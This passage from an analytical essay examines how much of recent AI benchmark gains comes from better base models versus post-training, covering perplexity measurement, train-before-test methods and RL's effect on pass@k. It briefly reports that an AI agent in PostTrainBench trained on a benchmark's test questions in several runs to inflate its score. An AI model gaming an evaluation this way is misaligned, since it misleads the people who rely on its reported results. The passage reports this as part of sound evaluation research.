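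| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 75.0% | 78.7% | 3.7 |
| GDPval (professional work in 44 occupations) | 83.0% | 84.9% | 1.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 57.7% | 58.6% | 0.9 |

These gains are modest for the first new base model in more than a year. The largest is also the least certain, because both percentages are consistent with a test of 48 problems, on which the gain would be four problems.

GDPval, in which experts judge whether a model's work is at least as good as a human professional's, allows a rough comparison on one scale. Kourabi and Patel put GPT-5.2 at around 71%. The score therefore rose about 12 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, which may share a base, and 2 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which almost certainly have different bases.

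The 2-point gain may understate what the new base is worth, because the last release on an old base has had months of RL, while the first release on a new one may have had far less. In terms of the two-by-two example, OpenAI's announcement covers only the old base with mature post-training and the new base with post-training that may still have been immature. The scores also don't account for token use. GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 on the same coding tests, so its lead at an equal token budget might be larger. GDPval scores above 80% also have less room to rise.

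### An open-weight family

Developers of open-weight models often publish the base along with the finished model, so readers don't have to guess whether the base changed. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 and its base in December 2024, and a month later released R1, which it trained from the same base with large-scale RL on problems that a program can check. DeepSeek's paper on R1 compares V3 with R1. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the score rose from 39.2% to 79.8%, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, it rose from 36.2% to 65.9%. SWE-bench Verified rose much less, from 42.0% to 49.2%. Accuracy in following formatting instructions fell from 86.1% to 83.3%, and accuracy on short factual questions in Chinese fell from 68.0% to 63.7%. DeepSeek attributes the last drop mainly to refusals that R1 learned in safety training, the same complication as in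 the GPT-5.2 dispute.

So with the base fixed, RL on mathematics and contest programming doubled one score but only somewhat improved work on real repositories. The same pattern held for the spring 2025 updates of both models, which still used the December base. In DeepSeek's own agent harness, the updated V3 scored 45.4% on SWE-bench Verified and the updated R1 scored 44.6%, so R1's additional reasoning training had brought no advantage on that test.

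DeepSeek-V3.1, from August 2025, reached 66.0% in the same harness, about 20 points higher. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 80.1% with reasoning turned on, against 81.0% for the updated R1. Agentic post-training could explain why agentic coding improved while science results stayed flat, but so could a change to the base model. DeepSeek had first trained the V3 base on another 840 billion tokens to extend the length of text it could handle, and agentic tasks produce very long texts. Without a model that has the extra tokens and the old post-training, nobody can say how much of the 20-point gain came from each.

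The company came closer to a controlled comparison a month later. It continued training its latest model on more than 900 billion tokens to fit a more efficient attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. It deliberately matched the post-training to the previous version's. SWE-bench Verified went from 68.4% to 67.8%. This suggests that continued training has little effect on the score when it is meant to improve efficiency without changing ability, as DeepSeek's was. The result doesn't apply to mid-training on code and agent traces, which raised agentic scores in NVIDIA's experiments. The final V3.2, in December 2025, kept the new attention mechanism, had much more RL, and scored 73.1%. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained it on 24,667 coding tasks, all extracted from GitHub. V3.2 could also reason between tool calls, so its higher score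 can't be attributed to the extra training alone.

### How to measure a base directly

An evaluator can compare how good two base models are by giving both the same unseen text and recording the probability each assigns to each actual next token. This test is needed because lineage alone isn't a measure of quality. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes the calculation, which averages the negative natural logarithm of those probabilities over the text.

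log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) ÷ T

Here T is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model assigned to the actual token, given all the tokens before it.

Suppose the next piece of a program is "return node;", which one tokenizer splits into three tokens: "return", " node" and ";". The model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which add up to 2.30, so the log-perplexity is 2.30 ÷ 3, or about 0.77. The perplexity is e raised to that power, about 2.15. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the model had given " node" a probability of only 0.01, the log-perplexity would have been 1.84.

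Now suppose a second model gives the whole text exactly the same probability as the first, but its tokenizer splits "return" into two pieces. The total is again 2.30, but the average over four tokens is 0.58, so the second model appears much better even though both predicted the text equally well. To compare models with different tokenizers, an evaluator should divide the total by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, usually the number of bytes. The example text has 12 bytes, so both models score 0.19 per byte.

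Researchers often express this in bits by dividing by ln 2, or about 0.693. The total of 2.30 then becomes 3.3 bits, or 0.28 bits per byte. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that bits are a natural unit because a compression program that uses the model's predictions can store a text without loss in almost exactly this total number of bits. Better predictions therefore allow more compression. The example normally takes 96 bits to store and could shrink to about 3.3.

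### What OpenAI published

Until late 2026, outsiders had almost no such measurements for closed models. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist released a series of them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), as a proposed basis for common safety limits across the industry. Pachocki argues that most other techniques in AI harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data, and that progress in training better compressors is key to understanding progress in AI. The accompanying chart runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and includes a further internal model. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, the chart covers 13 models, all tested on the same held-out data from OpenAI's codebase.

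overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column converts each one into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to the actual next token, assuming that OpenAI averaged over tokens with natural logarithms, as Raschka describes.

| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the actual token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
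| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| The range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The differences are averages over every token, and much of a program is easy to predict, such as closing brackets and repeated names. An improvement concentrated on the few tokens that require understanding the program would hardly change the average, so the differences can look small even between models this far apart in ability.

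Progress was also uneven. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the series, with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. Nine months at the second rate bring a larger improvement than the first rate brought in over three years.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing GPT-5.2 close to GPT-4, which is almost three years older, and GPT-5.5 close to GPT-4.5. Improvement begins with GPT-5.3 and continues steeply to GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. This agrees with Kourabi and Patel, who used different evidence ten months earlier.

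These readings don't fit well with either side of the dispute over GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.2 had a new base, that base predicted OpenAI's code hardly better than GPT-4 did. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 would have had the same log-perplexity if they shared an unchanged base, and they didn't, so OpenAI must have changed something before post-training between those two releases. It may have started a new pretraining run or trained an existing base further on more code, and the chart can't show which. This is a good reason to leave these models out of any comparison that needs a fixed base, and a better base may after all explain part of the 12-point rise on GDPval.

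GPT-5.5 illustrates the difference between a new base model and a better one. If the press description is right, OpenAI trained its base model from scratch, and the result predicted code about as well as GPT-4.5, which came out 14 months earlier. The new base may still have been a large practical advance, for instance if it was cheaper to run.

Raschka reads the data as confirming that pretraining has not plateaued, which is clearly right for 2026. For earlier years, the chart also fits a more qualified view. GPT-4.5 showed that a larger pretraining run still produced a better predictor, but OpenAI's main models did not benefit from it. Raschka would like to see the same values plotted against training compute. A plot against time doesn't distinguish a developer who found better methods from one who used more compute.

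That gap matters for explaining the 2026 acceleration. The user gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved those problems and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, using computing capacity that had grown in the meantime. gw proposes this as the default hypothesis, to be ruled out before concluding that AI has begun to speed up AI research. If it is right, part of the drop is catching up, and the steep rate may not last.

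The measurement has weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small. Mowshowitz reports a worry that the figures may not correct for a tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. Without a correction, the later base models would look worse relative to GPT-4 than they are, and part of the flat stretch up to GPT-5.2 would be an artifact. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested more generally that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

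On December 4, Anthropic published a loss curve for its own models, and it also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and stresses that it does not depend on RL. The two companies' values can't be compared without a common text and a correction for tokenizers, but the direction and relative size of the steps within one company's series are still informative.

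### From better prediction to better results

Pachocki's larger claim is that log-perplexity tracks intelligence. Lorica notes that falling loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, and Raschka finds it fascinating how well the measure still matches perceived performance. But OpenAI was also improving its post-training over the same years, so a correlation across its releases can't separate the effect of post-training from that of a better base model. The period from GPT-4o to o3 is more informative because only post-training was changing much. Capability rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss, so large gains are possible without a better base model.

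Some abilities depend on the base model more than others. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that a model's ability to reason without writing its steps down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Pachocki also observes that written reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. This suggests that outsiders who can't measure the base model can get a rough idea of whether it improved by comparing the old and new models on hard problems with written reasoning turned off. If the new model does better only when it can write at length, a better base is a less likely explanation. The test is imperfect, because post-training also affects short answers and some models don't let users turn reasoning off.

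Trends over time separate the two sources in a similar way. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) traces that acceleration to OpenAI. Anthropic's trend sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, when nostalgebraist suggests the company began large-scale RL. OpenAI's acceleration began while its main base models were hardly improving, so a better base model can't be the main reason.

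In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's log-perplexity began to fall much faster, but the ECI did not break from its trend. METR's researchers offered a possible reason on December 5, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports. According to the summary in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A base model that predicts better does not necessarily use long reasoning proportionally better, and most current benchmarks reward long reasoning. The same pattern could also appear if OpenAI had not yet given its newest base models as much RL as the old ones received.

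Open-weight models make it possible to put numbers on the two sources. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and measured the log-perplexity of each one's base with a correction for tokenizers. Ivanov then fitted a formula of this form:

predicted ECI = a − b × (log-perplexity of the base) + c × (release date in years)

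The last coefficient, c, is the yearly improvement among models whose bases predict equally well. It was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), and the formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress among models whose bases predict equally well was 52% as fast as progress overall (interval 35% to 75%).

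The half attributed to release date covers everything that improved over time apart from the base's predictions, so it can't all be credited to post-training. It includes longer reasoning at test time and training examples copied from stronger models, which helped open developers in particular. The formula also adds the two effects, which assumes that a year of post-training progress helps a weak base as much as a strong one, although RL has more successes to learn from on a strong one. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Still, this estimate uses more measured bases than any other here.

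### What log-perplexity misses

Developers of closed models rarely let outsiders query the base model, and the finished model can't substitute for it. Fine-tuning and RL shift the model's probabilities toward the kind of response that training rewarded, so the finished model may be far more capable than its base and still predict ordinary text worse.

The choice of text matters too. OpenAI tested on code, and developers have been putting more code into pretraining, so a falling curve could reflect that shift instead of better prediction in general. Ivanov's data are evidence against a large effect. Web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' knowledge cutoffs, gave strongly correlated results across the 19 models, and the choice among them barely changed the 52%. Results from individual datasets were less strongly correlated, so an evaluator should use several.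 However, Ivanov's models are all open-weight, and OpenAI's code is a single source from one company.

Even a perfect measurement of perplexity would show how well a model predicts text, not how well it performs tasks. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. In NVIDIA's mid-training runs, a more ordinary case, loss was too unreliable a guide for choosing a recipe. A lower log-perplexity is good evidence that a base model has improved, but it can't be converted into points on Terminal-Bench. Finding out how much of a score the better base accounts for requires giving both bases the same further training and running the test again.

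## Give both models the same practice on the task

Giving two finished models the same further training can also help explain a gap between them. A new model may lead an old one on Terminal-Bench because it had more practice at terminal work. If the old model catches up after both get the same practice, the difference in earlier practice is enough to explain the lead.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) developed this method for question-answering benchmarks in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They define "training on the test task" as any practice that uses knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training. This includes targeted post-training, but it also happens in pretraining. Some developers add question-and-answer data to the pretraining text, and others choose the data mixture that produces the best benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When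 Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, in which a classifier scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and the developer keeps the highest-scoring 10% of tokens.

Training on the test task differs from contamination because the model may never have seen a test question. It may only have learned, for example, how multiple-choice tests work. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider such training acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They fine-tune every model on the same, sufficient amount of task data before comparing scores, rather than trying to detect or forbid the training.

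### The original study

The study, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, covered 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. It used two of the most prominent benchmarks of the time, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The researchers divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports from about then began to mention practices such as putting instruction data into pretraining. They then fitted this formula:

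A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy and C is the compute used to pretrain it. r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU because each question has four options. Models do no better than guessing until log C reaches the threshold c_e. Above that threshold, α is the accuracy gained per unit of log C. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one. If a newer and an older model were pretrained with the same compute, every other term is equal, so θ is the newer model's predicted lead.

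Before any adjustment, θ was more than 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model for three passes over task data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, they used about 600,000 math examples. The older models gained far more from this training than the newer ones, and afterward θ was small and not statistically significant on either benchmark.

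This result alone doesn't prove that the newer models had been trained more on the task, so the researchers tried to produce the same lead deliberately. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data, and the copies outperformed the originals by about as much as the newer models had. The lead disappeared when both groups were trained further on the task.

Changing the question format gave more evidence. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no significant lead in that format, but they had a large one when the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. Scoring MMLU by continuation removed the newer models' lead there too. Memorizing the questions would probably have helped in both formats, so it is more likely that newer models had become better at multiple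 choice.

The adjustment also changed the order of the models. On GSM8K, the average model moved 7.7 places and one moved 21. The estimated gain in accuracy since November 2023, for a given amount of compute, fell to about a sixth of its unadjusted size. Many newer models were still better overall because their developers had used more compute in pretraining, which these comparisons hold constant.

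### More benchmarks, and a version with RL

The same group later applied the method, now called train-before-test, much more widely. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks and measured how well the benchmarks' rankings agreed using Kendall's τ. It is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. Practice raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks on average ordered about 76% of pairs the same way before practice and 88% after.

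Practice also strengthened the link between benchmark scores and prediction of ordinary text. For base models, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted the ranking afterward well, with an average τ of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models, τ was only 0.51, which is another reason to measure the base model instead of the finished one. This seems to conflict with NVIDIA's finding that prediction loss was too unreliable for choosing a recipe. But the largest of the 61 models had about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and ranking such different models is easier than ranking several versions of one model. For the same reason, the strong agreement between benchmarks may not extend to two frontier models of similar size. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning gave odd results, such as no improvement for more than a fifth of the models, and this may have made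 the method look more reliable.

Both studies used supervised fine-tuning, whose effect can depend heavily on the examples. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 worked examples from each of four sources in turn. Its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. They therefore replaced the examples with two rounds of RL. In the first round, the model practices on a single problem with a known answer, mainly to learn the format. In the second, it answers each of the benchmark's questions many times without seeing the solutions, and earns a reward for each attempt that matches its most common answer.

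Before this practice, fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model led their base by an average of 27 points. After the base and the fine-tuned models had all practiced, the lead nearly disappeared. Different test conditions may explain part of the change, because the earlier scores came from other groups' papers and the later ones from Wang and Heckel's runs. One fine-tuned model, trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, kept a clear lead, so it had probably learned something that models could not learn from short practice.

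Training on the test questions, even without the answers, could have caused overfitting. To check, Wang and Heckel trained on half of a benchmark and tested on the other half, and the scores on the two halves were almost the same. The method also takes fairly little compute. For one small model, it took 6.6 times as much as running the test, compared with about 32 times for supervised fine-tuning. But majority voting doesn't suit programming, because agreement between attempts at a program is a poor sign of correctness, and Wang and Heckel have not yet extended the method to agents.

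### How far targeted training can move one score

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) measured what targeted training can do when the base model is the same. It gave AI agents ten hours on one GPU to raise a small base model's score on a chosen benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B base to 89% on BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software functions with the right arguments. Google's tuned version of the same base scored 67%. Someone who saw only this test might conclude that the agent had produced the better model.

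The wider results show the opposite. Across four base models and seven benchmarks, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' official versions. The agents also had an easier job, because they could train a separate model for each benchmark, while each official model was tested on all seven. Rank and colleagues expect a model trained for ten hours on function calling to be less general than an official one.

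The 89% score should be read with some caution. In several other runs on BFCL, the same agent trained on the test questions, which the benchmark's publishers had stored in a file labeled as training data. An AI judge checked for this, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score. The 89% run must have passed the check, but the judge can miss cases.

Opus 4.6 raised the base models' average score on BFCL from 1.5% to 75.9%, but on AIME, the mathematics competition, only from 1.7% to 5.0%. Base models often fail because they give answers in the wrong format, and short training can correct that. A large gain on a test with a strict format is therefore weaker evidence of a better model than the same gain on hard problems.

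Training can also target the skills behind a benchmark. *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) runs a model in the target environment and has an AI analyst compare its successes with its failures. The analyst lists skills that the model lacks, such as finding the right customer record. The system keeps a skill if it is missing from at least 10% of failed attempts, and if it is missing at least 20 percentage points more often in failed attempts than in successful ones. For each skill it keeps, the system generates practice tasks and trains a small add-on with RL. It then combines the add-ons.

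The method raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 32.9% to 48.2% on τ²-Bench, a customer-service test, and from 26% to 41% on SWE-bench Verified. With an optimized prompt but no training, the model scored 8.6 points lower than the trained version on τ²-Bench and 10 points lower on SWE-bench Verified, so most of the gain required training. The newer Qwen3.6-27B reached 73.2% on SWE-bench Verified with the method, above the 72.8% listed for the much larger GPT-5.2-Codex on the public leaderboard. The difference is two tasks out of 500, and Qwen was trained specifically for this environment, while GPT-5.2-Codex is a general coding model. But finding the right record or file is useful in many jobs, so the skills Qwen learned may carry over to other tasks.

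### Equal practice for agents

The closest agentic experiments compare base models after the same fine-tuning. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) used the same datasets to post-train a Qwen base model and a version of it with extra agentic pretraining. The version with extra pretraining did better on web-search tests whichever dataset was used, although its scores varied considerably between datasets. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex used the same fine-tuning procedure throughout its agentic tests and found that tool interactions in pretraining improved results after both fine-tuning and RL. These experiments test whether one base model is a better starting point than another, but they don't show how much of the gap between two released agents comes from practice.

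To find that out, an evaluator with access to both models' weights could proceed as follows:

1. Collect practice tasks of the same kind as the benchmark's, but from other repositories or environments, and set some aside for validation.
2. Fix the harness, limits and grading, and run both models on the benchmark before any practice.
3. Fine-tune both on the same worked examples until each can operate the harness and finishes some of the tasks.
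4. Give both the same RL tasks, with the same number of attempts at each. Try several learning rates for each model and choose between them on the validation tasks, because a single rate may suit one model better.
5. Continue until neither model is still improving on the validation tasks, and then run both on the benchmark again.
6. Repeat everything with a different set of practice tasks and a new random seed.

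Suppose the old model scores 40% and the new one 70% before practice, and they score 60% and 75% after it. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 15, so practice of this kind can account for up to half the original lead. If the scores after practice were 60% and 90%, the gap would still be 30 points, and unequal practice would be a poor explanation for it. When both scores approach 100%, the gap has to shrink whatever its cause, so the benchmark must be hard enough that the new model still scores well below 100% after practice.

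The change in the gap combines four scores, which makes it noisy. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, its standard error is about 4 points if the errors in the four scores are independent, and variation between training runs adds more noise.

### The obstacles

Outsiders usually can't train closed models, or can do so only in ways the developer allows. The developer could run the comparison on its own old and new models, but outsiders would have to trust the result. Putting worked examples in the prompt is a possible but unreliable substitute for training. In PostTrainBench, worked examples raised the untrained base models' overall average from 7.5% to 18.1%, but their function-calling score only from 1.5% to 1.7%, even though training could raise that score greatly.

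RL on long tasks is also expensive. Mehta and colleagues' run took 13,824 attempts at coding tasks. Comparing two models with two sets of tasks and two random seeds would take eight such runs, or about 110,000 attempts. Singhal and colleagues found RL too expensive for their 120-billion-parameter model and reported only one short run on a smaller one. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (Zhang, 2026) leaves open whether fewer steps, smaller trainable add-ons or better-chosen data would give the same rankings at lower cost.

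Skipping the practice and testing the base models' potential directly would take even less compute. *APTBench* (2025) does this by converting agentic tasks into a form that base models can answer. It was built because scores on general benchmarks such as MMLU correlated only weakly with scores on SWE-bench Verified. NVIDIA tried other tests of base models, including one that asks for a file's final state given its edit history, but these tests, like prediction loss, were too unreliable to replace fine-tuning.

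The same training can also help one model much more than another for reasons unrelated to earlier practice. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), Qwen3-8B performed poorly in the test harness and could not benefit from agentic RL. RL worked better after moderate fine-tuning, so the procedure above includes some. But NVIDIA reports that very long fine-tuning can reduce what a model later gains from RL. A model that hardly improves may therefore have practiced already, be too weak to learn from the tasks, or have become harder to train. Recording how often its groups of attempts contain both successes and failures helps identify a model that is too weak.

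It is also unclear how much practice is enough. With too little, the less practiced model stays behind, and the remaining gap looks like a difference in quality. After short fine-tuning, the mid-trained version of NVIDIA's larger model led the plain version by 6 points on DeepSWE, and after three times as much fine-tuning it led by 4. The longer fine-tuning also lowered both versions' scores on BrowseComp, a web-research test, by 2.4 points. These are single runs and the differences are small, but they suggest that the best stopping point varies between benchmarks. An evaluator should set the stopping rule in advance and report scores at several stages.

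The practice tasks may also be worse than the ones a developer used. If a company trained its model on thousands of excellent private tasks, practice on public ones may not bring a rival model up to the same level. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that their method has difficulty correcting for such proprietary data.

### Whether readiness is part of quality

One objection is that a model that can do a job without further practice is better than one that can't. Most people use a model as it is, and a company choosing a coding agent for next week has little reason to care how a rival model would do after a month of RL. Zhang accepts this and says the two rankings answer different questions. Scores without practice show which model works best immediately, which is what someone who will use it unchanged needs to know. Someone who plans to fine-tune a model needs scores after practice,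 because they show which one adapts best to new data.

The objection is stronger when the aim is to find the source of a gain. Suppose a new model is good at terminal work because it reasons better in general, and the old model reaches the same score only after thousands of practice tasks. Equal practice would close the gap, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the new model's lead came from practice, when the result shows only that practice could have produced it.

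Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that changing the question format made the newer models' lead appear or disappear. An agentic study would need similar evidence, such as a lead that disappears when the evaluator changes the tools or uses a kind of task that neither developer is likely to have trained on. If the gap remains after practice that clearly improved the old model, a lack of that practice probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

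## Test whether reinforcement learning added ability or reliability

Equal practice can show that training explains a model's lead, but not how the training changed the model. Suppose RL raises a score from 30% to 60%. The model may have learned to do tasks it couldn't do before, or it may now succeed more often at tasks it could already do sometimes. Researchers disagree about which of these RL mostly does, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the debate as fundamental and unresolved.

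Whether reinforcement learning (RL) adds ability or reliability affects where a developer should put its effort, according to *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026). If RL mainly adds reliability, the base model limits what the agent can do, and raising that limit takes better pretraining. If RL adds ability, better RL can raise the limit too.

### Counting successes over many attempts

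The usual test gives each model many attempts at every task. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt will usually fail if it gets only one, but the chance that at least one of 64 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. If RL raised the model's single-attempt rate from 2% to 73%, the model would succeed as often in one attempt as it used to in 64, which would be a large gain in reliability but no evidence of new ability.

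An evaluator doesn't know the true success rate and has to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the standard estimate, from a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on code generation, is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. If one of four attempts succeeded, three of the six possible pairs contain no success, and pass@2 is 0.5. This estimator is correct on average for any k up to n. Putting the observed success rate of 25% into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives 0.44, and this method is too low on average. The evaluator then averages the pass@k estimates over tasks and plots the average against k. When k equals n, a task counts as 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did, so the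 right-hand end of the curve is the share of tasks that the model solved at least once.

### Curves that cross

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the dispute. They compared models before and after RL on problems whose answers a program can check. For mathematics, they used six benchmarks and tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They ran similar comparisons on programming problems and on mathematics problems with images.

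With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models led. After tens or hundreds of attempts, the models without RL caught up and then passed them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. More training widened this kind of gap. Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

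| RL steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model's success rate on a single attempt nearly tripled, while the number of problems it could solve at least once fell by about 43. Six different RL algorithms gave pass@256 scores between 67.0% and 69.7%, so the choice of algorithm made little difference. On the 2024 AIME competition, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL-trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

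RL makes a model's answers less varied, which could by itself lower the chance of a rare success. Yue and colleagues therefore made the RL-trained models sample more randomly, until their output was about as varied as the base model's. This improved their scores slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. They concluded that the base model is an upper bound on what RL of this kind can achieve.

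Other work supports the reliability reading. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right after it. The pre-RL model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, found that the questions a model could no longer answer correctly after RL outnumbered those it could answer correctly for the first time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) nearly matched RL's single-attempt results without RL, on the kind of problem used in RL training. Its method uses extra computation to choose text to which the base model assigns high probability. If better sampling can recover most of a gain, the base model must already have had most of the ability.

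### Lucky guesses

Mathematics graders usually check only the final answer, so they also give credit for lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would have a 0.1% chance of being right on one attempt, but about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues allowed on AIME.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that such guesses explain why base models catch up. They had an 8-billion-parameter model check the reasoning behind each correct answer several times, and counted an attempt only if its reasoning passed this check. The Qwen2.5-32B base model caught up with its RL-trained version under ordinary pass@k, but under the stricter measure the RL-trained model stayed ahead on the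 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is better evidence because the problems appeared after the base model's training. RL made less difference on two easier benchmarks and none on Minerva. The result also depends on a small judge model, which may favor the tidier reasoning that RL tends to produce, although Wen and colleagues checked some of its decisions by hand.

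Yue and colleagues had already checked whether the base model was guessing. They read its correct answers to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and for 24 of them found at least one answer with valid reasoning. On AIME, they found valid reasoning for five of the six hard problems where they could reach a clear verdict. They also note that a guess almost never passes a full set of programming tests, yet the curves crossed on programming too. Guessing therefore inflates the base model's AIME score but is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

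On agentic benchmarks, a wrong solution that the tests accept is the equivalent of a lucky guess. The audit of SWE-Bench Pro V2 described earlier found that the tests could accept a wrong solution on 23 of 100 sampled tasks, and a model is more likely to produce such a solution in 64 attempts than in one.

### Token limits and chance

A crossing on a graph may also be noise. The estimates at neighboring values of k reuse the same attempts, so separate error bars at each point aren't enough to establish that two curves cross. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, computed confidence bands that hold for all values of k at once and accepted a crossing only if the RL-trained model was clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one. Of nine public model pairs tested at the usual limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, one narrowly passed, and it failed after a correction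 for the number of tests. Yue and colleagues had relied on four of the nine pairs, including the one that narrowly passed.

The token limit can create or hide a crossing. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one 1.5-billion-parameter model ran out of tokens in 30.6% of its attempts before RL and 12.2% after, and the grader marked unfinished answers wrong. On the same 1,000 problems, the curves for the model before and after RL did not cross at 8,000 tokens. They crossed at 16,000, but not clearly enough to rule out chance, and at 32,000 the crossing met Yang's standard.

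Yang then tested four pairs on 1,060 competition problems absent from one of the main RL training sets, with 32,000 tokens and 128 attempts per problem.

| RL-trained model | Lead at k = 1 (points) | Lead at k = 128 (points) | Supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

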